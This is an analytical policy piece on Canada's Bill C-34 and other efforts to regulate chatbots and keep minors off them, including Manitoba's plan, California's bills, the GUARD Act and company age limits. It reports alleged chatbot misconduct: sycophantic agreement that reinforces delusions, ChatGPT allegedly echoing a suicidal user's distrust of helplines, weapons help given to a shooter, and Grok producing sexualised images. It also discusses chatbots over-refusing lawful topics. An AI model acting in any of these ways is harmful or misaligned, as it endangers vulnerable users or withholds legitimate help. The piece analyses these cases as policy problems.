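These rules would stop a platform from using a passport photo to target advertising. They would be harder to enforce when the platform infers age from account history, because it collected that information for other purposes and can keep it. It may already estimate its users' ages for advertisers.

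Laidlaw wants the bill to require reasonable security safeguards, since it requires "protection" without setting a standard. She also wants a third party independent of the platform to carry out the checks. This would prevent Instagram, for example, from linking a user's passport to the other data it holds about them. But an independent checker would not necessarily keep the passport safe, as Discord's experience with a contractor shows, so the security safeguards would still be needed.

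A third gap is that Section 27 limits how platforms can use the information, but not how much they can collect. A platform could ask for a full passport scan when a birth year would be enough, and still meet the condition as long as it used the scan only to check age.

Canada's private-sector privacy law partly fills these gaps. It already requires companies to limit the personal information they collect and to protect it with safeguards that suit its sensitivity, but the Privacy Commissioner can't fine a company for breaking those rules. If MPs wrote these rules into section 27, the Commission could enforce them with C-34's much larger penalties.

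Section 25 requires platforms to keep all records needed to show that they comply, while section 27 requires them to destroy the personal information they collect. A platform can probably satisfy both by recording the date, method and result of each check without keeping the document or image. But companies may be tempted to keep more. According to Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*, the Australian trial found that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age, which could lead companies to collect and keep too much. A regulation listing exactly what platforms may keep would stop them from using section 25 to justify keeping more.

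### Bill S-209 and the Privacy Commissioner

Laidlaw recommends borrowing stronger criteria from Bill S-209, a Senate bill that would require commercial pornography sites to keep out people under 18. S-209 follows an earlier Senate bill, S-210, which sought to limit young people's exposure to pornography through age checks, according to Gowling WLG's *What Bill C-34 means for online service providers in Canada*.

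Under S-209, cabinet would prescribe the permitted methods. It would first have to consider whether a method is highly effective, whether a third party at arm's length from the pornography site operates it, and whether it collects only strictly necessary data. The last two criteria address two of the gaps in C-34. S-209 also refers to best practices in privacy protection, which could help with security.

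S-209 is weaker in one respect, because cabinet only has to *consider* its criteria, while C-34 requires the Commission to be *satisfied* that a platform meets each condition. MPs could combine S-209's longer list with C-34's stricter wording.

The argument for an independent checker differs somewhat between the bills. Many people would hate to give their name to a pornography site, which may otherwise know little about them. Instagram often knows its users' names already, so the main danger is that it would add an official document or a face scan to a detailed profile. An independent checker helps in both cases, but requiring one for every check would prevent platforms from inferring ages themselves, which is the first and least intrusive step of the waterfall. Laidlaw's amendment would work better if it applied only to face scans and documents.

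Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne's position is between OpenMedia's and the government's. In a 2024 consultation paper, his office took the preliminary view that companies can check ages while protecting privacy, but should do so only where the risk to young people is high. He also asked MPs studying S-210 for stronger privacy criteria. By his office's reasoning, cabinet should name only services that pose a serious risk to children, which C-34 allows but doesn't require.

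Bill C-34 would give the Privacy Commissioner only an advisory role, while OpenMedia's fallback proposal would give him a veto over each age-checking method. A veto would be a much stronger safeguard, and it would also give platforms a list of methods they could safely use. But it conflicts with the government's privacy bill, C-36, which would end his private-sector role. If both bills pass, MPs would have to give the veto to someone else or let him keep that role.

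## Bill C-34: safety duties for AI chatbots

Bill C-34 gives chatbot operators duties over how their products behave, but its account limit doesn't cover chatbots. A 14-year-old who lost an Instagram account could still talk to ChatGPT. Ministers settled on this approach late, and were still debating an age limit for chatbots in mid-May.

### From a possible age limit to a set of duties

Early in the year, experts disagreed about whether an online harms bill should cover chatbots. In March, Geist (2026) argued that the old Online Harms Act was a poor model because it dealt with platforms where harmful posts can quickly reach a large audience, while nobody else sees a conversation with ChatGPT. Owen and Hayes wanted the bill to cover chatbots immediately. They cited Tumbler Ridge and the January "undressing" crisis, in which people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to create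 millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent. Geist's distinction fits Grok less well because Grok is built into the social network X. C-34 includes chatbots, as Owen and Hayes wanted, but sets separate duties for them, which partly meets Geist's objection.

On 14 May, *Canada is considering an AI chatbot ban for kids* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026) cited three unnamed sources who said the government would go ahead with a social media limit and was debating whether to extend it to chatbots. Ministers had not decided which chatbots a limit would cover, or whether it would end once a regulator was in place.

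Laidlaw, whom the government had consulted as a member of its expert group, had doubts about a ban. Speaking for herself, she told Osman and Patriquin that children don't necessarily need Instagram but do have legitimate uses for AI, including training for future jobs. She thought a broad prohibition could be challenged in court because a general assistant has so many benefits for learning and access to knowledge. A ban would also have conflicted with the government's plans to get more Canadians using AI. Even Haidt did not recommend one when he discussed the idea in Toronto that month, though he urged governments to move faster on AI than they had on social media.

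When Miller introduced the bill on 10 June, reporters asked why it had no age limit for chatbots. Global News reported that he called them "very much an evolving playing field" that needed more study, while social media had been researched for "decades". He said chatbots could be very damaging to children but could play an important part in education, and that it "did not feel appropriate to impose a minimum age restriction at this time".

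His point about education is stronger than his comparison of the research, and the Turkish experiment with hint-giving chatbots supports it. The comparison is weaker because researchers still disagree about what decades of social media studies show, and a lack of chatbot studies is not evidence that chatbots are safe.

The value of a homework assistant is also little evidence for the value of an app that offers a 13-year-old a virtual girlfriend. China regulates the two differently. Since 15 July, its rules have barred operators from offering under-18s virtual companions or romantic partners, and under-14s need a parent's consent for any human-like chatbot interaction, according to The Star's *How Canada's draft chatbot law stacks up on global scene* (2026). C-34, by contrast, applies the same duties to homework assistants and companion apps.

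### What counts as a chatbot

Under the bill, a chatbot service is an artificial intelligence system that meets five conditions:

1. It communicates over the internet.
2. The public in Canada can reach it through a website or an app.
3. It answers in natural language, in a conversational format, with adaptive, human-like responses.
4. People can use it, over several exchanges or sessions, to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy.
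5. Its developer or operator has not fully determined its responses in advance.

As with social media, the duties apply only to services that have enough users or that cabinet designates. Cabinet can designate a chatbot service that poses a significant risk of harm to people in Canada.

Whether the bill covers a system usually depends on the fourth condition, which concerns what people can do with the system, regardless of what the company built it for. The bill covers ChatGPT because some people treat it as a friend, even though most people who use it for recipes and spreadsheets never will.

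| Service | Human-like conversation? | Could simulate a relationship? | Unscripted replies? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant, such as ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered |
| Companion app, such as Replika | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered if it has enough users or cabinet designates it |
| Airline's customer-service bot | Often | Doubtful | Depends on the bot | Probably not covered |
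| AI answer above search results | Doubtful | Not from a single answer | Yes | Probably not covered, unless users can carry on a conversation |

An airline's customer-service bot that picks from scripted answers doesn't meet the fifth condition. One that runs on the same kind of model as ChatGPT does, and whether the bill covers it then depends on how tightly the airline has restricted it. Nobody could simulate a friendship with a bot that discusses only flights and baggage, but a lonely customer might be able to if he can get the bot to talk about his divorce. Cabinet can remove the doubt by exempting systems that "exclusively" serve a purpose set out in regulations. The Liberal resolution exempted customer-service bots outright.

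It is harder to tell whether search engines count as chatbots. The bill excludes search tools from its separate category of "online services", but not from its chatbot category. Osler also notes that the bill doesn't seem to define "artificial intelligence system". If Google uses one model for both its search answers and its assistant, Gemini, the result may depend on which part counts as the "system". People can plainly use the model to simulate a relationship, but they probably can't use the search feature that way.

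Children also talk to chatbots in less obvious places. *The Rise of AI Companions*, a paper from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids), mentions voice assistants such as Siri, Snapchat's My AI and interactive toys such as Folotoy's Kumma. My AI seems to meet the definition even though it is part of a social media app, so Snapchat could have duties under both halves of the bill. Toys may not be covered because, as the pseudonymous blogger arcanistzed points out in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a child talks to the toy itself, not to a website or an app. A toy that works through a parent's phone might qualify, but one that connects to the internet by itself probably wouldn't.

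That is an odd gap in a bill about protecting children. The blogger proposes a much broader category of public AI systems, which would include vehicles, headsets and robots. MPs could get most of the benefit of that proposal by adding devices to the second condition, since the fourth would still exclude systems that can't simulate a relationship.

### What operators would have to do

**Harmful content.** Operators must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that a chatbot will communicate harmful content to a user. The seven categories of harmful content are the same as for social media. They would cover realistic fake nudes of real people, like many of the Grok images, but they cover other chatbot risks poorly. Content that incites violence, for example, has to "actively" encourage or threaten it. The terrorism category includes instructions, but only for acts with a political, religious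 or ideological purpose. A chatbot that helped a user with no such motive improve a weapon, without encouraging or threatening violence, might therefore not be communicating harmful content. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar help of this kind.

**Harmful behaviour.** The bill would regulate chatbots "not only for what they say, but for how they behave across sustained interactions", as the lawyer Mehta (2026), in *Who controls the chatbot?*, puts it. Operators must reduce the risk of four types of behaviour:

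- posing as a human in a way likely to fool the user, or otherwise deceiving people about being an AI
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice on that basis that a user could reasonably be expected to rely on
- using "manipulative engagement techniques" to make or keep a user emotionally attached, where this could lead them to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality
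- encouraging self-harm, suicide or acts that could kill or seriously injure someone.

The Commission can add other types by regulation, so it could deal with weapons advice that way.

**Crisis intervention.** A chatbot must interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human help when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or seriously hurt someone.

**Transparency.** Each operator must publish a digital safety plan, as social media companies must. The plan must include a summary of any research the company has done or commissioned on harm from its chatbot. This could be the most useful part, because companies hold most of the evidence on how people use their products. However, they can leave confidential technical information out of the public version.

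Accredited researchers could ask the Commission for access to some of the data behind the plans, but not to users' conversations with chatbots. This protects their privacy but makes it harder to find out whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide.

Operators would have to give users an easy way to report a harmful reply, but would only have to confirm that they received the report. A social media company would have to tell the user what it did in response. Anyone in Canada could also write to the Commission about a chatbot, and an operator's employees could ask the Commission to keep their identities confidential. That might have mattered at OpenAI if, as the plaintiffs claim, the company's leadership overruled staff who wanted to call the police.

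Unlike an age limit, these duties protect adults as well as children. To protect under-18s specifically, operators must also build in whatever child-protection features the Commission prescribes, and a chatbot that gives access to pornography must check users' ages. The bill defines pornography as visual, so a companion app would need age checks if it generated sexual images, but not if its sexual content was only text.

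### One conversation under the crisis rule

Suppose a 15-year-old is working on a history essay with ChatGPT. She types that she is so far behind she wants to die. A few messages later, she says she has felt for weeks that nobody would miss her. Then she asks to get back to the essay.

Section 51 applies when a user "expresses" a suicidal ideation. The first message could be an ordinary exaggeration, but the section has no test of seriousness, and ideation includes thoughts without any plan, so a cautious company would treat the message as a trigger. The second message is a much clearer case.

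ChatGPT must then "immediately interrupt" the conversation and direct her to a crisis service. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment and let her interact with a human. Canada's 9-8-8 suicide crisis helpline takes calls and texts at all hours, so it would meet these conditions.

The bill doesn't specify what should happen when she asks to go back to the essay. ChatGPT could show the helpline number and carry on, pause for a few minutes or end the conversation. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, wants platforms to end it, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026). Ending the conversation would stop the chatbot from making things worse. But a girl who is cut off just after admitting something painful might keep it to herself next time, and she could start a new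 conversation within seconds.

If ChatGPT carries on instead, it has to interrupt each time she mentions the thoughts again, and by the fifth notice she may not be reading them. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times.

Other conversations would be even harder. A novelist may write a suicidal character's lines in the first person. A terminally ill patient may want to discuss medical assistance in dying, which is legal in Canada. A boy who types that he is going to kill his brother is probably annoyed. If he means it, it isn't obvious which crisis service is "appropriate to the situation", since a suicide helpline is for a different kind of emergency. The Commission can prescribe measures for these situations by regulation under section 52, and it should at least explain when a conversation may resume and where to direct someone who threatens violence.

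Section 51 also doesn't govern what the chatbot writes after the referral. Kristie Carrier of New Brunswick is suing OpenAI over the death of her daughter Alice, who died by suicide in Montreal in July 2025. According to paNOW, the suit alleges that ChatGPT first told Alice to seek help but later echoed her opposition to helplines, writing that they could "feel downright dangerous". No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

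If the allegations are true, the bill would have required ChatGPT to interrupt whenever Alice expressed suicidal thoughts. But a chatbot that agrees with a user's distrust of helplines isn't clearly encouraging suicide and may not be using a manipulative technique. MPs could fix this by amending section 53 to count discouraging a user in crisis from seeking help as a harmful behaviour. Carrier is asking the California court for more than the bill requires, including independent safety audits and "hard stops" for conversations about self-harm.

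Tessari L'Allié said the rules would probably have saved many lives, potentially including Alice's, if they had been in force. That is possible, but nobody has shown that interrupting a conversation prevents suicides, and Adam Raine died despite a chatbot's referrals.

### How good do the safeguards have to be?

For chatbots, the bill requires "adequate" measures against harmful content and harmful behaviour, without saying how the Commission should judge them. As arcanistzed notes, it does say so for social media, where the Commission must consider how well the measures work, the size of the service, the company's technical and financial capacity, and whether the measures discriminate. The crisis rule doesn't use the word "adequate". Read strictly, it requires measures that work every time, although a company that had exercised due diligence would have a defence.

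Supporters can reply that chatbots change too quickly for detailed rules in a statute, and that the Commission can issue guidelines and prescribe specific measures. That is a good reason to leave the measures to the Commission, but not to omit the general factors from the bill, since those won't go out of date.

The blogger also wants the Commission to consider how much control an operator has over the underlying model. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model can change its instructions and filter its replies, but it usually can't retrain it. Holding that company to OpenAI's standard is somewhat unfair. But a small companion app may be more dangerous to a lonely teenager than ChatGPT, and a company that can't make a model safe can choose another one. A company's small size seems a better reason to lower its penalties than to accept weaker safeguards.

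### Chatbots that agree too much

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, thinks the bill needs to do more about sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. He told The Canadian Press that chatbots "tend to affirm whatever the user is saying" because people like it, and that this can be very dangerous for some people, such as those with delusions. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after finding that it had made the model too sycophantic.

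Section 53 covers some of this. If a chatbot flatters a user to keep him talking and he stops seeing his friends, the operator may be in breach. But the clause applies only to manipulative techniques that encourage an emotional attachment. If a man believes his neighbours are spying on him, and a chatbot agrees in a neutral tone and suggests ways to collect evidence, it has strengthened a delusion without creating any attachment. Unless he talks about hurting someone or himself, no other duty clearly applies.

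The Commission could add sycophancy to the list of harmful behaviours, but it would need a workable definition, since chatbots are often right to agree with users. It could limit the rule to cases where agreement is dangerous. Testers could pose as users who have common delusions and count how often the chatbot confirms the delusions.

Leyton-Brown also worries about attachment to chatbots in general, even when nobody sets out to manipulate the user. The bill mostly doesn't regulate this, which seems reasonable for adults given how little researchers know about the long-term effects. The case for regulating it is stronger for children, and the Commission could do so through its rules on child-protection features.

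Enforcing the clause on attachment may require a company to look at more than one conversation because, as arcanistzed observes, a single exchange can seem harmless when the pattern over several months is harmful. To notice the pattern, the company would have to keep a user's conversations and analyse them for signs of dependence, which many users would find intrusive.

### Monitoring and over-blocking

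Critics concerned with civil liberties worry that the bill will make chatbots too cautious. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the crisis rule forces companies to monitor everything, because finding the dangerous conversations requires examining a vast number of lawful ones. It adds that the bill will shape what users can realistically discuss, even though it doesn't prohibit any user speech.

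The point about monitoring is correct, but software can recognise a suicidal message and show a helpline number without an employee reading it. The privacy risk grows if companies store the results or send flagged conversations to staff for review, and the bill doesn't prohibit either. Some conversations could also reach the Commission during an investigation. The bill automatically treats them as confidential only if the operator has promised the user confidentiality, and even then the Commission can disclose them in the public interest.

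Many interruptions would be mistakes. Suppose a chatbot has five million weekly users in Canada, and 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is OpenAI's estimate for its users worldwide. That makes 7,500 people a week. If the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 200 of the other users, it will interrupt about 6,750 people correctly and 25,000 by mistake, an error rate of nearly four in five interruptions.

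An error rate like that would be alarming for police reports, but here the harm depends on what "interrupt" means. If the chatbot shows a phone number and carries on, 25,000 people lose a few seconds each, which is minor compared with the benefit of reaching the other 6,750. If it ends the conversation, novelists, nurses and history students will regularly lose their work, and people who only wanted to talk about a bad week will lose that outlet. The over-blocking argument therefore applies mainly to the hard stops that Carrier and Tessari L'Allié want.

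Companies could also become too cautious and refuse to discuss suicide or violence at all, because they would face large penalties for missing a crisis and none for refusing a legitimate question. The bill partly corrects for this on social media by not requiring measures that unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression, but the chatbot sections have no such clause. The Commission must consider freedom of expression when it makes rules, and one of the bill's stated purposes is to let people benefit from chatbots, but neither provision gives companies the same protection.

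When the Commission judges whether measures are adequate, arcanistzed would require it to consider, among other factors, the risk that they wrongly restrict or interrupt harmless conversations. This is the best remedy on offer. MPs could also copy the expression clause from the social media sections, which should be uncontroversial, and apply both provisions to the crisis rule.

### What the companies say

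The big AI companies have responded to the bill politely but vaguely. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing document for ministers, quotes Google as "committed to working with the federal government" on higher safety standards for all platforms. Meta said it wanted "safe, positive online experiences for young people" and was assessing the bill. Neither statement addresses the chatbot duties, though both companies run large chatbots.

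OpenAI doesn't seem to have taken a public position on C-34. In February it promised to connect users with local helplines, which is similar to what the crisis rule requires, so it may have little objection to that part. But it is arguing in California that the US constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as speech, so it probably wouldn't welcome a regulator that can prescribe how its chatbot behaves.

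### Could regulations add an age limit later?

The bill probably doesn't let the government or the Commission set a general minimum age for chatbots by regulation. Sections 27 and 28, which contain the age limit of 16, apply only to social media services. ChatGPT isn't one because its primary purpose isn't communication among users.

Section 21, on child-protection features, applies to chatbots too, but a court would probably not read it as allowing the Commission to keep children off them. The bill's examples, such as parental controls, assume that children are using the service. If section 21 also allowed the Commission to keep children out, Parliament would hardly have needed separate sections on a minimum age for social media.

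Sections 50 and 54 require chatbot operators to implement "any measures" that regulations prescribe to reduce the risk of harmful content or harmful behaviour. The Commission might use section 54 to keep minors away from a particular feature, such as romantic role-play that encourages dependence, by arguing that this reduces the risk of manipulation. It would have much more trouble justifying a rule that kept a 15-year-old from using ChatGPT for algebra.

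The Commission could, however, require age checks on chatbots without an age limit, for example to make special accounts for children work. The privacy conditions on social media age checks, such as destroying the information afterwards, would not automatically apply. The Commission could include similar conditions in its rule, and it would have to consult the Privacy Commissioner and publish a draft before making the rule.

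A general age limit for chatbots would therefore need an amendment, and no such proposal seems to be before the committee. It isn't among the main changes Law discussed in early December, and Collins reported that Miller was considering an extension to gaming platforms. It also isn't among the requests from Geist or from OpenMedia, which Schuler summarised. The committee hasn't started voting on amendments, so a member could still propose one. The chair would then have to decide whether it went beyond the scope of the bill the House approved at second reading.

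The simplest amendment would add chatbots to sections 27 to 29, which would also let the operator of a safe assistant apply for an exemption. To set an age limit for companion chatbots alone, MPs would have to write a new definition, because the bill's current one covers anything that people *can* use to simulate a relationship and so doesn't distinguish Replika from ChatGPT. If MPs make neither change, the next fixed opportunity is the general review of the Act, which the minister must begin within three years of the review section coming into force.

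## Attempts to bar minors from chatbots: Manitoba, California, the US Congress and Character.AI

Bill C-34 would leave chatbots open to children of any age. Other governments have tried to keep minors off some or all chatbots, and several companies have done so voluntarily. The broadest plan is in Manitoba, where Premier Wab Kinew wants to keep children off all AI chatbots.

### Manitoba's plan

Kinew announced the ban on 25 April 2026 at a New Democratic Party fundraiser in Winnipeg. He told about 900 supporters that the designers of social media and chatbots had "optimized them to hack our children's reward system", according to CP24's *Social media ban for children to roll out, Manitoba premier says* (2026). He gave no age limit and didn't explain how a province would regulate companies based abroad.

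CTV News' *We're doing this* reported that the ban would cover "youth 16 and under", which would bar 16-year-olds from using ChatGPT, but later reports put the limit at under 16. Kinew said he would fine only the companies, never parents or children, and that the fines would probably include "some numbers with b's in them".

CJME reported that by 13 May he was describing a commissioner or regulator who would first try to persuade companies to make their products safer, then fine those that refused. This approach sounds closer to C-34's exemptions than to a ban.

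The first phase would be in schools. Education Minister Tracy Schmidt compared it with the province's 2024 restrictions on cellphones in classrooms, and Kinew said teachers would have to stop using YouTube in class. This phase is easy for a province to carry out because it can tell schools which tools to use without checking anyone's age or dealing with a foreign company.

But the classroom is an odd place to start. The Louis Riel School Division in Winnipeg is piloting an AI tutor that helps students without doing their work for them. Its superintendent, Christian Michalik, contrasted a student using such a tool under a teacher's guidance with a young person alone with AI late at night, according to CP24's *Manitoba education minister says social media ban could start in schools* (2026). A ban limited to schools would remove the tutor without preventing late-night use.

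Kinew justified treating the two technologies alike by saying that, on a technical level, there is "no difference between AI and social media". Social media feeds do run on machine learning, but they select other people's posts, while a chatbot generates its own replies. Much of the danger on Instagram comes from strangers and classmates, whom Meta can only partly control. A chatbot company is responsible for every word its product generates for a child, and can change how the product behaves.

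Kinew said in May that measures might not be in place until 2027, and Progressive Conservative opposition leader Obby Khan accused him of pretending to have a plan. The government doesn't seem to have introduced a bill since then. The Manitoba Law Library's *Legislative Update* (2026), which runs to 24 November, lists nothing on children's use of social media or chatbots. Manitoba therefore has no legal definition of the chatbots it intends to ban.

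Most other provinces have talked mainly about social media. In Newfoundland and Labrador, however, the opposition Liberals proposed a ban for school-aged children that included chatbots, according to VOCM's *Liberals calling for social media ban for kids under 16* (2026). The Government of British Columbia (2026) said it was watching Manitoba "with keen interest".

### Could a province enforce it?

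Kinew says Manitoba can act because provinces regulate consumer protection. He suggested requiring companies to put protections for children in their terms of service. He also suggested that a company may be engaging in an unfair business practice if it knows its platform's users are children and tailors its algorithm to them.

The constitution gives provinces power over "property and civil rights", which covers most consumer law, and gives the federal Parliament power over telecommunications that cross provincial borders. In *Irwin Toy* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec could ban advertising aimed at children under 13, even on television, which is a federal responsibility. Quebec's law applied to advertisers, not broadcasters. A chatbot ban would apply directly to the service, so OpenAI could argue that its case is different. But OpenAI sells a product over the internet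 and doesn't run the network, so it looks more like the advertiser than the broadcaster. Manitoba therefore seems to have a respectable argument that a province can impose such a ban.

C-34 would not necessarily override a provincial limit. Courts set aside a provincial law if nobody can obey both it and a federal law, or if it frustrates the federal law's purpose. In 2005, the Supreme Court let Saskatchewan ban tobacco displays that federal law allowed, because a shop could obey both laws by hiding the cigarettes. A chatbot company could likewise obey both laws by turning away children in Manitoba. It might still argue that Manitoba was frustrating C-34's stated purpose of letting people benefit from chatbots. A social media platform that the Digital Safety Commission had examined and exempted would have a stronger argument of this kind.

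A limit would also have to satisfy the Charter, and the Centre for Free Expression's *Would Banning Children from Social Media and AI Be Constitutional?* (2026) says a ban would "probably not" be constitutional.

Even with the power to legislate, Manitoba would have trouble enforcing a limit. Companies would have to determine users' locations as well as their ages, and a VPN can hide a user's location. Children can also borrow devices. US authorities recently arrested an Ohio man on charges of luring a 10-year-old Manitoba girl into sending explicit images, and an affidavit says she had created a Snapchat account on an older relative's phone. An age signal from that phone would have identified her as an adult.

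In 2025, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered X, a foreign platform, to pay $100,000 for failing to comply with an order about an intimate image. Manitoba would have to police millions of private conversations rather than a single image.

In the CP24 report on schools, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection said that Manitoba could act alone but that a federal law would make its ban stronger. Miller said in April that any social media ban had to be national, according to spon.ca's *Any social media ban for kids must be national in scope* (2026). Winnipeg columnist Brodbeck (2026), in *Halting social media harm requires national solution*, also preferred federal rules to a patchwork of provincial ones. If C-34 passes, it will cover most of the social media half of Kinew's plan, but Manitoba would still have to act alone on chatbots.

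### California's two bills

California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter one, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms. These harms included encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating, holding sexual conversations, and putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety. Geist's *Government Has a Choice* recounts Newsom's warning that such a broad prohibition could amount to a total ban on minors' use of AI.

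His reading was plausible, because a company can almost never show that a language model is incapable of a bad reply. If a chatbot gives teenagers a dangerous answer once in every million replies and sends them ten million replies a day, its maker can foresee ten dangerous answers a day. That company would probably have broken the law under AB 1064, but it might well satisfy C-34, which requires "adequate" measures.

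Supporters of the bill, including Common Sense Media, expected companies to build safer chatbots for children. Some might have, but a company whose product is mostly for adults could have avoided the risk more cheaply by turning minors away.

Newsom signed the other bill, SB 243, and it took effect in January 2026. It lets minors keep using companion chatbots and requires operators to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI
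- have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm
- restrict sexually explicit content for users they know are minors, and regularly remind those users that the chatbot isn't human.

People injured by a violation can sue. New York took a similar approach in 2025, setting disclosure and safety rules without banning access.

SB 243 does fairly little to keep minors from becoming attached to chatbots. It requires reminders that the chatbot is AI at least every three hours, so a 14-year-old who talks to a virtual boyfriend for two hours every night may never see one. A reminder would probably not change much anyway, since most teenagers with a virtual boyfriend already know it is software.

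The protections for known minors also give operators a reason not to find out who is a minor. A separate California law, AB 1043, addresses this by requiring operating systems, from January 2027, to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device and to pass an age range to apps. A companion app that receives the range "13 to 15" can't easily claim it didn't know the user was a minor. This system also doesn't require adults to show ID.

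### Congress and Australia

In May, Osman and Patriquin reported that the US was considering a bipartisan pair of House and Senate bills to set minimum ages for companion chatbots. The best-known proposal is the GUARD Act, which the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would bar under-18s from AI companions, which it defines as chatbots designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. C-34's definition covers anything people *can* use that way, so it reaches many more products.

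The bill would ban minors from using AI companions, but its age checks would apply to everyone who uses any AI chatbot. As introduced, it would require each user to have an account and verify their age, and a typed date of birth would not be enough. Adults who wanted help with a spreadsheet would have to prove their age, and they could no longer use a chatbot without signing in, which ChatGPT currently allows.

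Australia avoids much of this by regulating content. Since March 2026, it has required a wide range of online services to check the age of users who try to access material unsuitable for children. Among chatbots, the rule covers only those that can produce sexual or graphic content, according to Osman and Patriquin. Companies that break it face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A company can avoid the age check by removing that capability, or limit the check to the part of its product that needs one, so a 15-year-old can still get help with algebra.

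The Australian approach does little to address children's attachment to chatbots, though. A chatbot that never mentions sex could still tell a lonely 13-year-old that it misses her when she is at school. China's ban on virtual companions for under-18s directly covers that case.

### What companies have done themselves

In October 2025, Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It was facing lawsuits from the families of Sewell Setzer and other young users at the time. The company first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit in stages. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company identified minors by combining its own age estimates with checks by an outside provider.

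Character.AI presumably staged the wind-down because it expected some teenagers to find a sudden stop hard.

An age limit can also affect many adults. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, and fewer than one in ten said they were under 18. To exclude up to two million teenagers, it had to assess the ages of at least 18 million other people, some of whom had probably lied about being adults.

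Character.AI's ban is at least a partial test case, although Geist argued in May that there was no good test case for a chatbot ban. The company's own data can't show whether the ban helped, because Character.AI can't tell whether teenagers who left are sleeping better or using a worse chatbot on another site. To find out, researchers would have to follow former users and compare them with similar teenagers who never used Character.AI.

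In January 2026, Meta similarly said it would pause teenagers' access to the AI characters in its apps while it built a new version with parental controls, but would still let them use its general assistant.

The makers of general assistants have set different minimum ages. OpenAI requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's consent until 18. Since January 2026, it has also used account behaviour to estimate which ChatGPT users are under 18 and given them stricter settings. Adults mistaken for teenagers can take a selfie to get the normal version back. Anthropic's stated minimum age for its chatbot, Claude, is 18, which is already stricter than the limit Kinew proposes, and the company closes accounts that it finds belong to minors.

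Companies can drop voluntary rules, including age limits, whenever they like. Meta called its own age restriction temporary from the start. Geist argues that safety duties should be enforceable, citing Anthropic's retreat from the central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing dangerous capabilities.

### Which chatbots would a limit cover?

Geist points out that "AI chatbot" is not an established legal category. A law that named products like ChatGPT and Claude would leave the same models available through other companies' apps, while a broader law would also cover Google's search summaries, Microsoft's Copilot in Word and the AI features in Apple's operating systems. Read literally, Kinew's plan might require a Grade 9 student in Winnipeg to use a word processor with the AI switched off.

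The plans and rules define the category in different ways, and their effects on an ordinary student differ accordingly.

| Plan or rule | What brings a chatbot under it | Could a 15-year-old still use ChatGPT for homework? |
|---|---|---|
| Manitoba's plan | Being an AI chatbot | No |
| AB 1064 (vetoed) | Simulating a lasting relationship, unless the chatbot isn't foreseeably capable of the listed harms | Doubtful |
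| GUARD Act (as introduced) | A design that encourages or facilitates a simulated relationship | Probably, after an age check |
| Australia's rule | The ability to produce sexual or graphic content | Yes, without that content |
| Meta's pause | Being one of Meta's AI characters | Yes |

Defining what is covered is therefore a serious problem for a general ban but a manageable one for a narrower ban. Meta had the easiest task because it knows which of its products are characters. A legislature has to write a definition that still covers those products if companies rename them to avoid the ban.

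### What would teenagers lose?

The loss would be largest for schoolwork and for students with disabilities. A teenager with dyslexia might use a chatbot to simplify a dense textbook page. The Louis Riel tutor is the kind of tool that avoided most of the harm to learning in the Turkish experiment. Geist adds researching a medical condition, learning to code and exploring questions of identity. A 15-year-old may not want to ask a parent or teacher about some of these.

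Almost all of his examples involve a general assistant. They are good reasons to reject Manitoba's plan, but they are little help in deciding whether a 13-year-old should have a virtual girlfriend. Companion apps may relieve loneliness for a while, as they did for adults in the short experiments. But a teenager who lost access to one could still talk to ChatGPT about a bad day.

### Where would they go instead?

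Geist expects that teenagers who can't use ChatGPT or Claude would turn to open-source models on their own laptops, or to foreign services with no safety staff. The big companies at least direct suicidal users to help and have reputations to protect. The general worry is reasonable, though Claude is a poor example because Anthropic already excludes minors.

The effect of a ban on total harm depends partly on which teenagers switch to another chatbot. Suppose 100 teenagers use ChatGPT and all face the same risk. A ban makes 80 of them stop and sends 20 to an unsupervised model. Total harm would rise only if the new model were more than five times as dangerous, which is a high threshold. But the teenagers who care most about their chatbot have the strongest motive to find another, and some of them will be the most vulnerable. If those 20 had accounted for 80% of the harm, total harm would rise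 if the new model were more than 1.25 times as dangerous.

Many teenagers would probably stay on the services they already use and pretend to be adults. Geist cites early figures from Australia showing that roughly 70% of under-16s who had been on social media still had access to at least one restricted platform. He expects worse results for chatbots because users can reach the same models in many ways.

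Teenagers who evade a ban could be a bigger problem for chatbots than for social media. OpenAI now gives users it believes are under 18 a more cautious version of ChatGPT. A ban would remove that version, so a 15-year-old who got past the age check would get the adult one. OpenAI would also have less reason to improve its protections for teenagers if it could tell regulators it had no teenage users.

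### Who would have to prove their age?

A general ban would require age checks in search engines, office software and every other product that includes a chatbot. Geist thinks Canadians would then have to give ID to verification companies for much of what they do online. The American law professor Eric Goldman calls such systems "segregate-and-suppress" because they sort all users to restrict some of them.

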